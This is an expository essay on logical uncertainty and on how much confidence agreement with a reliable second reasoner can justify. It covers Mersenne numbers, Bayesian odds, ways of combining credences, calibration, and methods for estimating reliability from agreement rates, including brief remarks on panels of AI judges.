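# How much confidence agreement with a reliable reasoner can justify when you cannot check the answer yourself

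## Reasoning with limited resources and a second opinion

Some questions have answers that a reasoner could work out in principle but not with the resources available, such as whether a 21-digit number is prime or whether a long draft proof contains a gap. Answering them takes more calculation but no new observations. Philosophers call the doubt that remains in such cases logical uncertainty. A common way to reduce it is to get a second opinion from a reasoner that has been right in the past. If that reasoner reaches the same answer, how much belief the agreement can justify is a problem for epistemology (the theory of knowledge and justified belief), probability theory and the theory of computation.

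In what follows, the *agent* is the reasoner with limited time and computing power who must decide how much to believe. The *companion* is the second reasoner. A *verdict* is the answer either of them gives to a question, whether or not it is correct.

### Mersenne's mistake

In 1644 the French priest Marin Mersenne listed the exponents n up to 257 for which he believed 2^n − 1 is prime. The list included 67, but 2^67 − 1 (147,573,952,589,676,412,927) is not prime. According to *The Biggest Known Prime Number* (Conrad, 2018), Édouard Lucas proved this in 1876 by a method that does not produce the factors, and Frank Nelson Cole found them in 1903. They are 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287.

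Mersenne knew that he could not check such a number. He wrote that "all time would not suffice for the test" of whether a number of 15 or 20 digits is prime, as Archibald translates him in *Mersenne's Numbers*. He relied on a pattern instead. In 1647 he stated that 2^p − 1 is prime whenever p is a prime that exceeds an even power of two by 3 or less. Since 67 is 64 + 3, this implied that 2^67 − 1 is prime. That belief was false as a matter of arithmetic, yet it is hard to call Mersenne irrational for being unsure, or even for leaning the wrong way.

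He was irrational according to the standard theory of probability. A probability here measures how strongly someone believes a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. A claim that must be true gets probability 1, and when two claims cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. "Must be true" is usually read to cover every logical truth, so a person who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic has to be certain of everything that follows from them, including that 2^67 − 1 is composite. This requirement is called logical omniscience.

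The main argument for the rules of probability applies to mathematical claims too. Someone who gives a claim probability 0.9 should be willing to pay up to 90 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if the claim is true. If a person's probabilities break the rules, a bookmaker can sell that person a set of tickets, called a Dutch book, each at an acceptable price, that together lose money in every possible case. A single ticket would be enough against Mersenne, who claimed that 2^67 − 1 is prime, because the number is composite and a ticket on its being prime cannot pay out in any possible case.

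### Hacking and Gaifman on the limits of calculation

Ian Hacking's *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967) rejected that use of "possible". For Hacking, a case is possible for a person who has not yet excluded it by looking or by reasoning. In 1644 Mersenne had not ruled out that 2^67 − 1 was prime, so it was possible for him that the ticket would pay. On this view, a sure loss that only a better calculator could foresee is no sign of irrationality. Observing and calculating both remove possibilities and take time and effort, and Hacking proposed that a theory of rational belief treat the time and effort of both alike.

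One worry is that this excuses laziness, since a person who never reasons excludes nothing and so never breaks a rule. Hacking answered that calculation, like observation, is worth doing when the better decisions it leads to outweigh the effort, and that someone who refuses an easy and useful calculation can be criticized for that. This seems right, and it has the attractive implication that the same ignorance can be a fault in a logician but not in a beginner.

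Haim Gaifman took the idea further in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004). Gaifman's probabilities are local, meaning that they cover a limited stock of sentences and have to be coherent (obey the rules of probability) only with respect to the logical connections the agent can establish within that stock. Suppose the stock contains A, "2^67 − 1 is prime", and B, "193,707,721 divides 2^67 − 1", and the agent sees that B rules out A. Then the probabilities of A and B cannot add up to more than 1. If B is not in the stock, that constraint does not apply, and the agent can coherently give A a probability of 0.9. Once the agent adds B and carries out Cole's multiplication, the probability of B becomes 1 and that of A must become 0.

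No machine, however fast, could reach omniscience, so reasoning with limited resources is not just a concession to human weakness. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, study assignments that give probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic and show that no formula of arithmetic can define one. If a formula did, "has probability 1" would define "is true" for arithmetical sentences, and Alfred Tarski proved that arithmetic contains no such definition. A program that computed such an assignment would yield a formula defining it, so no such program exists either. Mercier and colleagues then consider a weaker requirement, based on what the axioms prove instead of what is true. Formulas can define some of the resulting assignments, but still no program can compute them.

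A program can assign provisional probabilities and keep improving them. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) describe an algorithm that does this for every statement of arithmetic and learns to predict patterns of truth and falsehood, often long before it has the resources to evaluate the statements. At any stage, its assignments may still violate the rules of probability. MacFie's *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017) argues that any sensible theory has to trade the quality of beliefs against the computation they require, and that an assignment nobody can compute cannot be the right trade-off.

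### Stones, odds and Bayes' rule

Gaifman's approach allows for evidence that falls short of proof, and an example shows why such evidence deserves some belief. A dealer has 1,000 stones, 100 of them diamonds and 900 glass. A laboratory could identify any stone, but the dealer cannot afford that. A scratch test costs almost nothing, and 99% of the diamonds pass it, as do 2% of the glass stones. The dealer picks a stone at random and it passes.

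The *conditional probability* of A given E, written P(A | E), is the probability that A and E are both true divided by the probability that E is true. Here 99 diamonds and 18 glass stones would pass, so the probability that this stone is a diamond, given that it passed, is 99/117, or about 85%.

The same sum is often easier in *odds*, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Before the test the odds on a diamond are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. That starting point reflects the *base rate*, which is how probable an answer was before any test or verdict came in. Bayes' rule then gives the odds after the evidence E:

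$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(\text{not } A \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not } A)} \times \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid \text{not } A)}$$

The last fraction is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. For the scratch test it is 0.99/0.02, or 49.5. Multiplying 1/9 by 49.5 gives odds of 5.5 to 1, which is the same 85%.

The stone was a diamond or a piece of glass before anyone scratched it, and its nature did not depend on chance. Nobody thinks that this makes the 85% meaningless. So the bare fact that a number is already prime or already composite is no objection to holding a probability about it. Put numbers in the sack instead of stones, put full factorization in place of the laboratory, and let the scratch test be some quick arithmetical check that primes pass more often than composites do. The calculation goes through unchanged. (People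 who need large primes for cryptography rely on quick tests that involve random choices.)

Cole's work on 2^67 − 1 is a real example. Cole (1903), in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*, began with a table of quadratic remainders, which are roughly the remainders that square numbers leave when divided by the number under study. The next step is to try to isolate individual primes from the table. If repeated attempts fail, Cole wrote, there is "a strong presumption amounting almost to certainty" that the number is composite. This sign is fallible, since another attempt might succeed. For 2^67 − 1, Cole could not break up several products, and he called the conclusion inevitable, "especially in view of Lucas's prediction". Relying on both his own quick test and Lucas's matching prediction, he searched for factors among the first sixteen million natural numbers, found none, and kept searching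 by another method until he found them. The second search would have been a poor use of his time if he had not been quite confident that the factors existed.

### A record of 200 questions

Lucas's verdict gave Cole some reason for confidence, but Cole did not put a number on how much, and we can't get one from a single historical case. An artificial example with a full record is more useful.

An agent and a companion have each answered the same 200 yes/no questions and agreed on 164. The agent has since *audited* 60 of those 164, meaning it settled each question by a full computation or proof. The shared answer was correct in 59 of the 60.

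| Record so far | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Answered by both | 200 |
| Same verdict | 164 |
| Different verdicts | 36 |
| Same verdict, audited | 60 |
| Same verdict, audited, correct | 59 |

The agent now works on a new question for as long as it can and answers yes. The companion also answers yes. An audit would settle the matter, but the agent lacks the resources to run one. How confident should it be that the answer is yes?

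Real audits are not quite as final as those in the example. Lucas admitted that he had verified the primality of 2^127 − 1 only once, and Archibald thought it important that E. Fauquembergue checked the work in 1914. Maurice Kraïtchik concluded in 1922 that 2^257 − 1 is composite but was unwilling to guarantee the result, which D. H. Lehmer also reached. Conrad reports that even the record prime announced in January 2018 was verified separately on four computers as a consistency check. People also rely on agreement when they assess proofs.

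The answer "59 in 60" may be about right, but the agent needs to know three things before it can rely on it.

One is how reliable the pair has been. *Reliability* is the proportion of correct verdicts that a reasoner gives over a stated class of questions. The definition needs a class because, as MacFie points out, the best possible output on a single question is the true answer, so a method of answering shows its quality only over many questions. The figure of 59 in 60, about 98%, is the *accuracy of agreed verdicts*, the proportion of correct answers among the questions on which the two agree. It can differ greatly from the reliability of either reasoner. Exactly one of the pair was wrong in each of the 36 disagreements, and both were wrong in the one failed audit, so they gave at least 38 wrong verdicts in total. At least one of them has therefore made 19 or more mistakes in 200 and has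 a reliability over those questions of 90.5% at best. Nobody has audited the other 104 agreed verdicts, and the agent knows only that the companion concurred on them.

The agent also has to know whether the errors are independent. *Independence* means that, given the correct answer, whether one reasoner is right gives no information about whether the other is. If the companion tends to go wrong exactly where the agent does, its agreement on a hard question adds little. This is harder to see with yes/no questions, because there is only one way to be wrong, so any two mistaken verdicts match. Mersenne and Lucas made a *shared error*, which is a wrong verdict that both reasoners give to the same question. Mersenne left 89 off his list, and Lucas announced in 1891 that "after long calculations" he had found 2^89 − 1 to be composite. In 1911 R. E. Powers proved that it is prime. Until then, Mersenne's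 guess and Lucas's long calculation, more than two centuries apart, had agreed. The agreement alone could not have shown whether the two men had a common source of error or had both been unlucky.

Lastly, the agent has to know whether the new question is like the old ones. Mersenne's rule gives correct answers for the exponents 7 and 19, which are 4 + 3 and 16 + 3, and people could already check those in his day. It fails for the larger exponents 67, which is 64 + 3, and 257, which is 256 + 1. Gottlob Frege, whom MacFie quotes, thought this sort of inference was generally unreliable in arithmetic, which has "none of that uniformity" that makes induction reliable elsewhere. The dealer's stone came out of the sack at random, whereas 2^67 − 1 is a particular number that belongs to many classes at once. Roughly 1 in 46 whole numbers of its size is prime. Of the 55 numbers 2^p − 1 with p a prime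 up to 257, 12 are prime, or more than 1 in 5. Both base rates are correct, yet they differ by a factor of ten. The agent's 59 in 60 is likewise a rate for one class of questions, and the new question may be longer or harder than anything in that class, or may have reached the agent for a reason that none of the earlier ones did.

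## What one agreement is worth when reliability is known

Suppose that the agent knows both reliabilities. The agent gives a correct verdict with probability p and the companion with probability q, whether the true answer is yes or no, and their errors are independent. Both say yes to a new question. If the true answer is yes, the probability of this is pq. If the true answer is no, both have made a mistake, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − q). When yes and no were equally probable beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

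$$P(\text{the agreed answer is correct}) = \frac{pq}{pq + (1-p)(1-q)}$$

*Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) traces the formula to an 1857 article on testimony by George Boole. If p and q are both 0.9, the result is 0.81/0.82, or about 0.988. In odds, each verdict favors the answer by 9 to 1, and the two together favor it by 81 to 1.

Out of 100 questions, two such reasoners will on average both be right on 81, both be wrong on 1 and disagree on 18. Nearly all their mistakes fall among the disagreements, which is why the answers they agree on are so often right. Out of 200 questions, they would on average agree on 164, the same number as in the agent's record. This match doesn't show that the assumptions hold for the agent and its companion, since a pair with unequal reliabilities or partly shared errors could produce the same count.

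When two equally reliable reasoners disagree, their verdicts cancel, leaving the odds where they started. In a larger group, only the difference in number between the two sides matters. Easwaran and colleagues give the example of jurors who are each 80% reliable, where a unanimous vote of ten justifies exactly as much confidence as a vote of 1,010 to 1,000. Many people would trust the unanimous ten more, and in practice with good reason. If 2,010 jurors really were independent and 80% reliable, they should split about 1,608 to 402, so a near tie is strong evidence that they are not.

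### When the answer was improbable to begin with

The figure of 0.988 depends on even starting odds. Suppose instead that only 1% of 10,000 claims are true. Both reasoners say yes to 81 of the 100 true claims and to 99 of the 9,900 false ones. So of the 180 claims that get two yes verdicts, 81 are true, or 45%. A third independent yes from an equally reliable reasoner would raise this to 88%.

The two reasoners also agree on "no" for 8,019 false claims and 1 true one. Across all their agreements, they are right 8,100 times out of 8,200, the same 98.8% as before. An agent who knew only that overall figure would badly overrate an agreed yes and slightly underrate an agreed no.

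"90% reliable" is also ambiguous, as Easwaran and colleagues note about witnesses in general. It may mean that the witness says yes to 90% of true claims, or that 90% of the claims they say yes to are true. In this example, the first figure is 90% and the second is about 8%.

### Many ways to be wrong

If a question has ten possible answers instead of two, mistaken verdicts no longer have to match. Suppose the ten answers are equally probable beforehand and each reasoner, when wrong, is equally likely to give any of the nine wrong ones. The probability that both are wrong is still 0.01, but they match in only one ninth of those cases. The probability that an agreed answer is correct becomes

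$$\frac{0.81}{0.81 + 0.01/9} \approx 0.9986$$

The chance of error has dropped from 1 in 82 to 1 in 730.

This gain comes from errors being scattered across different wrong answers. If nearly all of them fall on one tempting answer, perhaps because it is what people get when they forget to carry a digit, two mistaken reasoners will nearly always match and the figure falls back toward 0.988. Agreement on the tempting answer is even weaker evidence. Suppose that, whenever that answer is wrong, it accounts for 90% of each reasoner's mistakes. If both reasoners give it, the probability that it is correct is only about 92%.

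The same reasoning lies behind the familiar argument that independent witnesses would rarely give the same false report. Wesley Salmon used this argument in 1984, in a passage that Hudson (2026) examines in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*. Salmon held that if several witnesses at a crime scene agreed on the license number of a cab, their agreement would greatly strengthen our confidence in it, even if none of them was particularly reliable. For example, suppose two witnesses each get the number right only one time in ten and otherwise report a random string of six letters and digits. There are about 2.2 billion such strings, so a match favors the number they give by about 27 million to 1. Real witnesses' errors are not random and are more likely to coincide, as when two people both mistake an 8 for a B.

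Hudson rejects all arguments of this type, partly because they make support too easy to get. Under these arguments, a researcher could rerun any procedure that does better than chance, make some trivial change each time, and count each new result as further support, pushing a claim's probability as high as it can go. Scientists plainly don't get strong support that easily. Hudson thinks the arguments permit this because once we assume the claim is true, the result of one run no longer affects the probability of the next.

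I think this last step is mistaken, and the formula does not permit the maneuver.

A program with a bug will make the same mistake when someone runs it again. Even given the correct answer, its first wrong output makes a second one almost certain, so its errors are not independent. Hudson comes close to this diagnosis by blaming common causes unrelated to the truth of the claim.

Hudson's other examples show how such causes work. If the cab has a trick plate that displays a false number, ten witnesses with good eyesight will all report the same wrong string. Three people in the sixteenth century might each have believed that the sun goes round the earth, one because the Church taught it, one after finding Copernicus unconvincing and one after reading Ptolemy. These cases show that agreement does not guarantee truth, and that a large number of possible answers gives no protection when something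 leads everyone to the same wrong one. They are still consistent with a claim of 98.8%, which allows for one agreed error in every 82 cases.

Hudson recommends using different procedures to learn different things, then checking whether the results fit together. A sweet taste, a whitish interior and a crunchy texture together suggest an apple. Galileo's observations of Venus and Jupiter counted against an earth-centered universe because they did not fit it, no matter how many people had agreed on it. Hudson proposes this instead of counting agreements, but an agent can do both. The modern form of Lucas's test for 2^67 − 1 ends in a remainder, which is zero only if the number is prime. Two people who both report "composite" have agreed on one of two possible answers. If they also report the same nonzero remainder, they have agreed on a number of up to 21 digits, and unrelated slips are no longer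 a serious explanation for the match.

### Combining degrees of confidence

A companion may report a degree of confidence instead of a plain yes. Easwaran and colleagues propose a simple rule for this case, which they call Upco, short for "updating on the credences of others" (a credence is a degree of belief). The agent multiplies its own odds by the companion's. If both are 70% confident, each has odds of 7 to 3, and the product is 49 to 9:

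$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.7}{0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3} \approx 0.845$$

This is Boole's formula with degrees of confidence in place of reliabilities. The combined confidence is higher than either person's own, which Easwaran and colleagues call synergy.

The best-known alternative is to average the two opinions. Two people who are each 70% confident stay at 70%, and the average cannot exceed the higher opinion. In an example from the philosopher David Christensen, a doctor is 97% confident about a drug dosage, having allowed for possible slips in calculation, and learns that an equally qualified colleague has independently reached 96% confidence in it. Averaging would wrongly lower the first doctor's confidence to 96.5% even though the colleague has confirmed the result, while Upco raises it above 99.8%.

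Averaging one opinion at a time also makes the result depend on the order. Someone with credence 0.3 who meets a person at 0.5 and then one at 0.8 ends at 0.6, but ends at 0.525 if the order is reversed. Upco gives about 0.63 in either order.

Easwaran and colleagues regard full Bayesian updating as the correct standard and present Upco as a shortcut. The shortcut gives the same result if the companion's numbers have the right evidential strength, so that a report of 70%, for example, is 7/3 times as probable when the claim is true as when it is false. The companion's report must also be independent of the agent's, given whether the claim is true. If two advisers have already adjusted to each other's opinions, multiplying in both of their new figures counts each original opinion twice.

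The agent must also avoid counting shared background knowledge twice. Easwaran and colleagues imagine friends in Southern California who all know that 80% of days there are sunny. If each is 80% confident of sun on Saturday, nobody has learned anything new, so their confidence should stay at 80%. To combine two opinions, the agent should multiply their odds and then divide by the shared starting odds. For the claims with a 1% base rate, a reasoner who knows the base rate and reaches a yes verdict should be only about 8% confident, with odds of 1 to 11. Multiplying two such opinions gives odds of 1 to 121, as if the second yes were evidence against the claim. Dividing by the starting odds of 1 to 99 gives 9 to 11, or 45%, which is correct.

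With more than two possible answers, you have to apply the rule to the full list. Suppose you have no idea when Bob's birthday is, and Alice is sure it is April 8 or 9 but can't say which. If you ask only "Is it April 8?", Alice's 50% looks like no information, and the yes/no rule leaves your probability for that date at 1 in 365. If you apply the rule to all 365 dates, it correctly rises to 50%.

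Upco can apply to mathematics even when the agent and the companion start from the same axioms, because the companion makes a separate attempt to work out what the shared evidence implies. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Updating on the evidence of others*, credit Franz Dietrich with showing that, for opinions about objective chances, Upco in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own. Two people working out the same sum seem to have no evidence to add in that sense. Easwaran and colleagues answer with a case in which diners divide a restaurant bill in their heads. All of them can see the total, but each can make a mistake that the others don't, and that is enough for Upco to apply.

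Agreement can justify more confidence about a calculation than about a chance event. Suppose two people know that a coin is either fair or lands heads two times in three. However strongly they agree, neither should become more than two-thirds confident of heads. Confidence in the answer to a sum has no such limit, because the answer is already fixed.

### The agent's own verdict as an instrument reading

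All these calculations treat the agent's verdict just like the companion's. An outsider who saw both verdicts would do the same, but the agent has gone through the reasoning. White (2009), in *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers*, asks whether we should regard our own faculties as one more instrument that is more or less reliable. He discusses but does not fully endorse a rule that treats them this way, under which my confidence in a conclusion should equal the reliability I would have expected of myself before I reached it.

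A case in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism* (Schoenfield 2015) shows the rule's appeal. A pilot calculates that there is enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Ground control then warns that the plane's altitude can impair reasoning, and that pilots who do such calculations there get the right answer only half the time. A cocky pilot might reply, "I did the calculation, there is enough fuel, and that's what I concluded, so this must be one of the times I got it right." This reply is circular because it relies on the calculation's result to show that the calculation was right. Calibrationism avoids the circle by requiring confidence to match the calculation's reliability, estimated without relying on its result. On this view, the pilot should be 50% confident that there is enough fuel.

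The main objection to setting confidence equal to reliability is that this rule leaves out the reasons behind the verdict. Sliwa and Horowitz, in *Respecting All The Evidence*, describe Anton, an anesthesiologist whose evidence supports dose B and who correctly concludes that B is right. Anton then gets credible but false news that he has eaten a drug that leaves doctors only 60% reliable. A colleague, Anna, has the same evidence and gets the same news, but has wrongly concluded that dose A is right. Under the rule, Anton should be 60% confident in B and Anna should be 60% confident in A, and both count as fully rational. Sliwa and Horowitz think Anna has made a mistake that the rule doesn't account for. They propose that both doctors should be 60% confident in B, the answer the evidence supports.

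Schoenfield objects to both versions. Calibrating to one's own verdict makes rationality too easy, because in many cases a belief would have to meet no other requirement. Calibrating to what the evidence supports has a strange result. A pilot who miscalculates and then learns that pilots like them are right 60% of the time should be 60% confident in the opposite of the answer they calculated.

The second version is little use as advice for the agent in our example. The axioms of arithmetic imply the correct answer, so under this rule Mersenne should have favored "composite" for 2^67 − 1, but he couldn't have known that without a calculation he was unable to do. The rule may still be a good standard for judging his reasoning afterwards. But an agent deciding how much to rely on an answer it can't check has to start from the verdict it actually reached.

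The agent's reasons can still count, because they help determine which value of p to use. Suppose the agent is right 90% of the time overall, but 99% of the time when a cross-check has come out as expected and only 70% when it has run out of time. The agent can see which situation it is in. If a companion with reliability 0.9 agrees, the answer is about 99.9% probable in the first situation and 95.5% in the second. The agent must not then add its own verdict as further evidence. Easwaran and colleagues similarly argue that giving one's own opinion extra weight would mean becoming more confident merely by consulting oneself.

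The agent also cannot take its reasons at face value. Sliwa and Horowitz point out that if Anton stayed fully confident in a long series of dosages, he could count them all as correct and conclude from that record that the drug had not affected him, without checking any of the doses.

Philosophers still disagree about whether calibration fits the standard theory of probability. *Higher-Order Evidence and the Dynamics of Self-Location* (2022) argues that it is compatible with Bayesian updating, given a modest constraint on how beliefs about one's own place in time should change. *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism* describes problems with the traditional view and defends a new version. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, however, argues that we cannot coherently treat our reasoning like any other instrument while being rationally uncertain about what rationality requires. This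 problem may be less serious for the agent here, who is unsure whether a number is prime but not necessarily about what it would be rational to believe.

### Agreement with an unreliable reasoner

For yes/no questions with even starting odds, the formula implies that a bad reasoner's agreement is evidence against the agent's answer only if that reasoner does worse than chance. Suppose the agent's reliability is 0.9. A companion who is right half the time is unreliable, and its agreement leaves the agent's confidence at 90%. A companion who is right only 20% of the time is anti-reliable. Its agreement lowers the agent's confidence to about 69%, and its disagreement would raise it to about 97%. Easwaran and colleagues call such people anti-experts and handle them by reversing the odds they report.

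Anti-reliable people are probably much rarer than they seem. Someone who knows nothing about a subject will get almost every open question wrong, but about half of the yes/no questions right. To do much worse than that on yes/no questions, a person's answers have to depend on the truth in some way but go against it. This happens when a contrarian rejects whatever the experts say, and then the information in the contrarian's answers really comes from the experts.

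When a question has many possible answers, agreement from a companion who is usually wrong can still support an answer. In the earlier example with ten equally probable answers and evenly scattered errors, a companion who is right only 20% of the time does twice as well as chance. If the companion gives the same answer as the agent, the probability that the answer is correct rises from 90% to about 95%.

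Unwelcome agreement can also suggest that the agent has made the companion's mistake. Someone who had concluded that 2^67 − 1 is prime, and then learned that a follower of Mersenne's rule agreed, would have reason to ask whether the same pattern had influenced them both. If it had, the agent should lower its estimate of its own reliability on that question. If the agent had never used the pattern, the agreement would give it little reason to suspect that mistake.

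## What a record of past agreement shows

The calculations so far treated both reliabilities as known. In practice the agent has to estimate them, and it may have little evidence except how often it and the companion have agreed.

### Agreement without audits

Suppose the agent had audited nothing and knew only that the two of them agreed on 164 of 200 yes/no questions, or 82%. Each of the 36 disagreements includes one wrong verdict, and each question they both got wrong adds two. They could both be wrong on anywhere from 0 to 164 questions, so their average reliability could be as high as 91% or as low as 9%. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) proves the same limits for a language model that answers two versions of each question.

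Disagreement is more informative about accuracy than agreement is, because two experts who disagree cannot both be perfect, whereas complete agreement is compatible with any score (Corrada-Emmanuel 2025, *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*). Corrada-Emmanuel works out which scores are possible when nobody has an answer key. On a ten-question yes/no test, there are 286 possible combinations of how many questions have yes as the correct answer, and how many of those and how many of the rest a reasoner got right. Knowing that the reasoner said yes four times and no six times reduces these to 35, which still include both a perfect score and zero.

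Corrada-Emmanuel's *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) uses this logic to build alarms for AI models that grade other models. An alarm goes off only when the judges' verdicts prove that at least one judge falls below a required standard. If our agent required both reasoners to be more than 91% reliable, the 36 disagreements would set off the alarm. Such an alarm never goes off falsely, but the absence of an alarm is no reason to trust the judges.

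The agent can learn more if it makes assumptions. Suppose the errors are independent, and each reasoner is as accurate when the true answer is yes as when it is no. The agreement rate a is then pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which rearranges to

$$2a - 1 = (2p - 1)(2q - 1)$$

If p is the probability that a reasoner is right, 2p − 1 measures how far the reasoner is from guessing. It is 0 for someone who tosses a coin, 1 for someone who is always right and negative for someone who does worse than chance. For an agreement rate of 0.82, the two reasoners' values must multiply to 0.64. Two reasoners who are each right 90% of the time fit this (0.8 × 0.8), and 98.8% of their agreed verdicts are correct. Two who are each wrong 90% of the time also fit (−0.8 × −0.8), but only 1.2% of their agreed verdicts are correct. A perfect reasoner paired with one who is right 82% of the time fits too (1 × 0.64), and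 all of their agreed verdicts are correct.

If the agent can also assume that both reasoners do better than chance, the accuracy of agreed verdicts must lie between 98.8% and 100%, regardless of which reasoner is better. That is a lot to learn without an audit, but nearly all of it comes from the assumptions.

Equal accuracy on both kinds of question matters as much as independence. Two people who answer "composite" for every 21-digit number always agree, so the formula would imply that they are either both always right or both always wrong. In fact they are right about 45 times in 46 and wrong about every prime. Their errors still count as independent, because the correct answer determines whether each of them is right.

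### Adding a third reasoner

A third reasoner can settle which of the many possible pairs the agent is dealing with. Number the agent 1, the companion 2 and the newcomer 3, and suppose that all three make independent errors. There are now three agreement rates and three unknown reliabilities. Multiplying the two equations that involve the agent and dividing by the one that doesn't gives

$$2p_1 - 1 = \pm\sqrt{\frac{(2a_{12} - 1)(2a_{13} - 1)}{2a_{23} - 1}}$$

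and the other two reliabilities follow in the same way. Suppose the third reasoner agrees with the agent on 148 of the 200 questions and with the companion on 148. The agreement rates are 0.82, 0.74 and 0.74, so the fraction is 0.64 × 0.48/0.48, or 0.64. Its square root is 0.8, which makes the agent 90% reliable. With different agreement counts for the third reasoner, the same 164 agreements between agent and companion lead to a different conclusion:

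| Agent and third agree on | Companion and third agree on | Agent's reliability | Companion's reliability | Third's reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 148 | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| 150 | 132 | 100% | 82% | 75% |

Because of the plus-or-minus sign, the first row would look the same if the three were right 10%, 10% and 20% of the time, so the agent has to assume that they do better than chance. Questions with more possible answers can remove this ambiguity. With ten options and evenly scattered errors, two reasoners who were never right would agree on only one question in nine, far below 82%. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) proves that, for questions with three or more options, agreement among pairs and triples can determine the reliabilities of a group of language models, assuming each model's reliability doesn't vary from question to question.

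The method is also sensitive to small changes in the counts. In the second row, if the companion and the third reasoner had agreed on 130 questions instead of 132, the agent's estimated reliability would be 101.6%.

Shared errors are a more serious problem because the result can look reasonable. Suppose all three reasoners are 80% reliable, but the agent and the companion share 22 errors, while the third errs independently of both. The agent and companion still agree on 164 questions, and each agrees with the third on 136. The formula then estimates that the agent and companion are each 90% reliable, which is too high, and that the third is 72.5% reliable, which is too low. An agent that trusted these estimates would expect 98.8% of the verdicts it shares with the companion to be correct, but only 142 of the 164, or about 87%, are.

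### Methods for larger groups

This failure also occurs with real data. In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2014), Platanios, Blum and Mitchell derived an equivalent formula and tested it on NELL, a program that sorts noun phrases from the web into categories such as rivers and foods. For each category, NELL has several classifiers that use different clues, such as the spelling of a phrase or the words around it. The researchers checked the formula's estimates against correct labels for about 20,000 phrases in each of 15 categories. With three classifiers, the estimates missed the true error rates by 2.8 percentage points on average, which is a lot when many of those rates are below 10%, and some estimates were impossible. Pairs of classifiers were wrong together roughly nine times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent, although NELL's designers had worked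 hard to make them independent.

Platanios and colleagues then dropped the assumption of independence. Without it, infinitely many combinations of individual and shared error rates fit the same agreement rates, so they chose the combination closest to independence. With four classifiers, this cut the average miss to 0.5 points. The method did less well with classifiers that used people's brain activity to identify which passage of a novel they were reading, where the average miss was 11 points with four classifiers and 4.4 with eight. An agent that can compare its answers with only one other reasoner can't use this method to determine how reliable either is, because infinitely many pairs of reliabilities fit a single agreement rate even when the errors are independent.

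You can also check answers to logically connected questions against each other. A companion that calls 2^67 − 1 prime and also says that 193,707,721 divides it is wrong about at least one of these, and you can tell without knowing which. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, added such constraints and estimated accuracy to within a few percentage points on four real data sets.

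An older method, published by A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene in 1979, allows for the possibility that a reasoner is better at recognizing one answer than another. *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels* (2012) describes a version for computer classifiers. The method estimates how often each reasoner gives each verdict for each true answer. It starts with provisional answers, perhaps those of the majority, and uses them to estimate everyone's error rates. It then uses those error rates to revise the probability of each answer, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. The usual version assumes that errors are independent given the true answer. If most of the group share a mistake, the method can treat the mistake as the truth and underrate any reasoner that avoided it.

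For yes/no questions, three reasoners are enough. Each has two error rates, one for each true answer, and the base rate makes seven unknowns in all. Three yes/no verdicts can form eight patterns whose frequencies add up to 1, which supplies seven independent numbers. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) shows how to recover the base rate μ, the proportion of questions whose answer is yes:

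$$\frac{T^2}{C_{12}C_{13}C_{23}} = \frac{1}{\mu(1-\mu)} - 4$$

Here yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Each C is the covariance of two reasoners' verdicts, which measures how much they vary together, and T is the corresponding three-way average. The right side is 0 when half the answers are yes and about 97 when either 1% or 99% are, so the agent still needs some reason to think that the reasoners haven't got everything backwards. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) uses the same two-way and three-way patterns to rate and combine larger groups.

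With three reasoners, all seven numbers are needed to estimate the seven unknowns, so none are left to test the independence assumption. A fourth reasoner would help, because four verdicts give fifteen numbers for nine unknowns.

An agent with only one companion can use a second set of questions in place of the third reasoner. This is the Hui–Walter approach from epidemiology, which *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) applies to computer classifiers. Each set gives three independent numbers, so two sets with different base rates give six, as many as there are unknowns (four error rates and two base rates). The agent might use ordinary 21-digit numbers for one set and numbers of the form 2^p − 1 for the other, since primes are much more common among numbers of that form. But the method assumes that each reasoner's error rates are the same on both sets, and a shortcut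 that works for one kind of number may fail for the other.

AI developers now face these problems when they use language models to judge other models' work. *AGORA* (2026) finds that when the quality of the work varies continuously but Dawid and Skene's method sorts it into a fixed number of classes, some error remains however many items the judges rate. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that correlated errors made a panel of nine AI judges only about as useful as two independent ones, so a larger panel does not guarantee a better estimate.

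### What 60 audits add

Auditing agreed verdicts avoids the assumption of independence altogether, because an audit exposes shared errors along with the rest.

The agent found 59 correct answers in 60 audits. A simple estimate uses a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised, which adds one success and one failure to the record:

$$\frac{59 + 1}{60 + 2} = \frac{60}{62} \approx 0.968$$

This is the probability that the next agreed verdict is correct, assuming that the agent considered every accuracy from 0 to 1 equally plausible before the audits and that the order of the cases makes no difference. The starting assumption matters little here. An agent that initially expected 90% accuracy, as firmly as if it had already seen ten verdicts, nine of them correct, would arrive at 68/70, or about 97.1%.

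The estimated error rate is uncertain. If 7.7% of agreed verdicts were wrong, 60 audits would turn up at most one error only about 5% of the time, so 7.7% is the one-sided 95% upper bound on the error rate. Even with no errors in 60 audits, the bound would have been 4.9%. To bring it below 2%, the agent would need 236 audits with no more than one error, but it has only 164 agreed verdicts.

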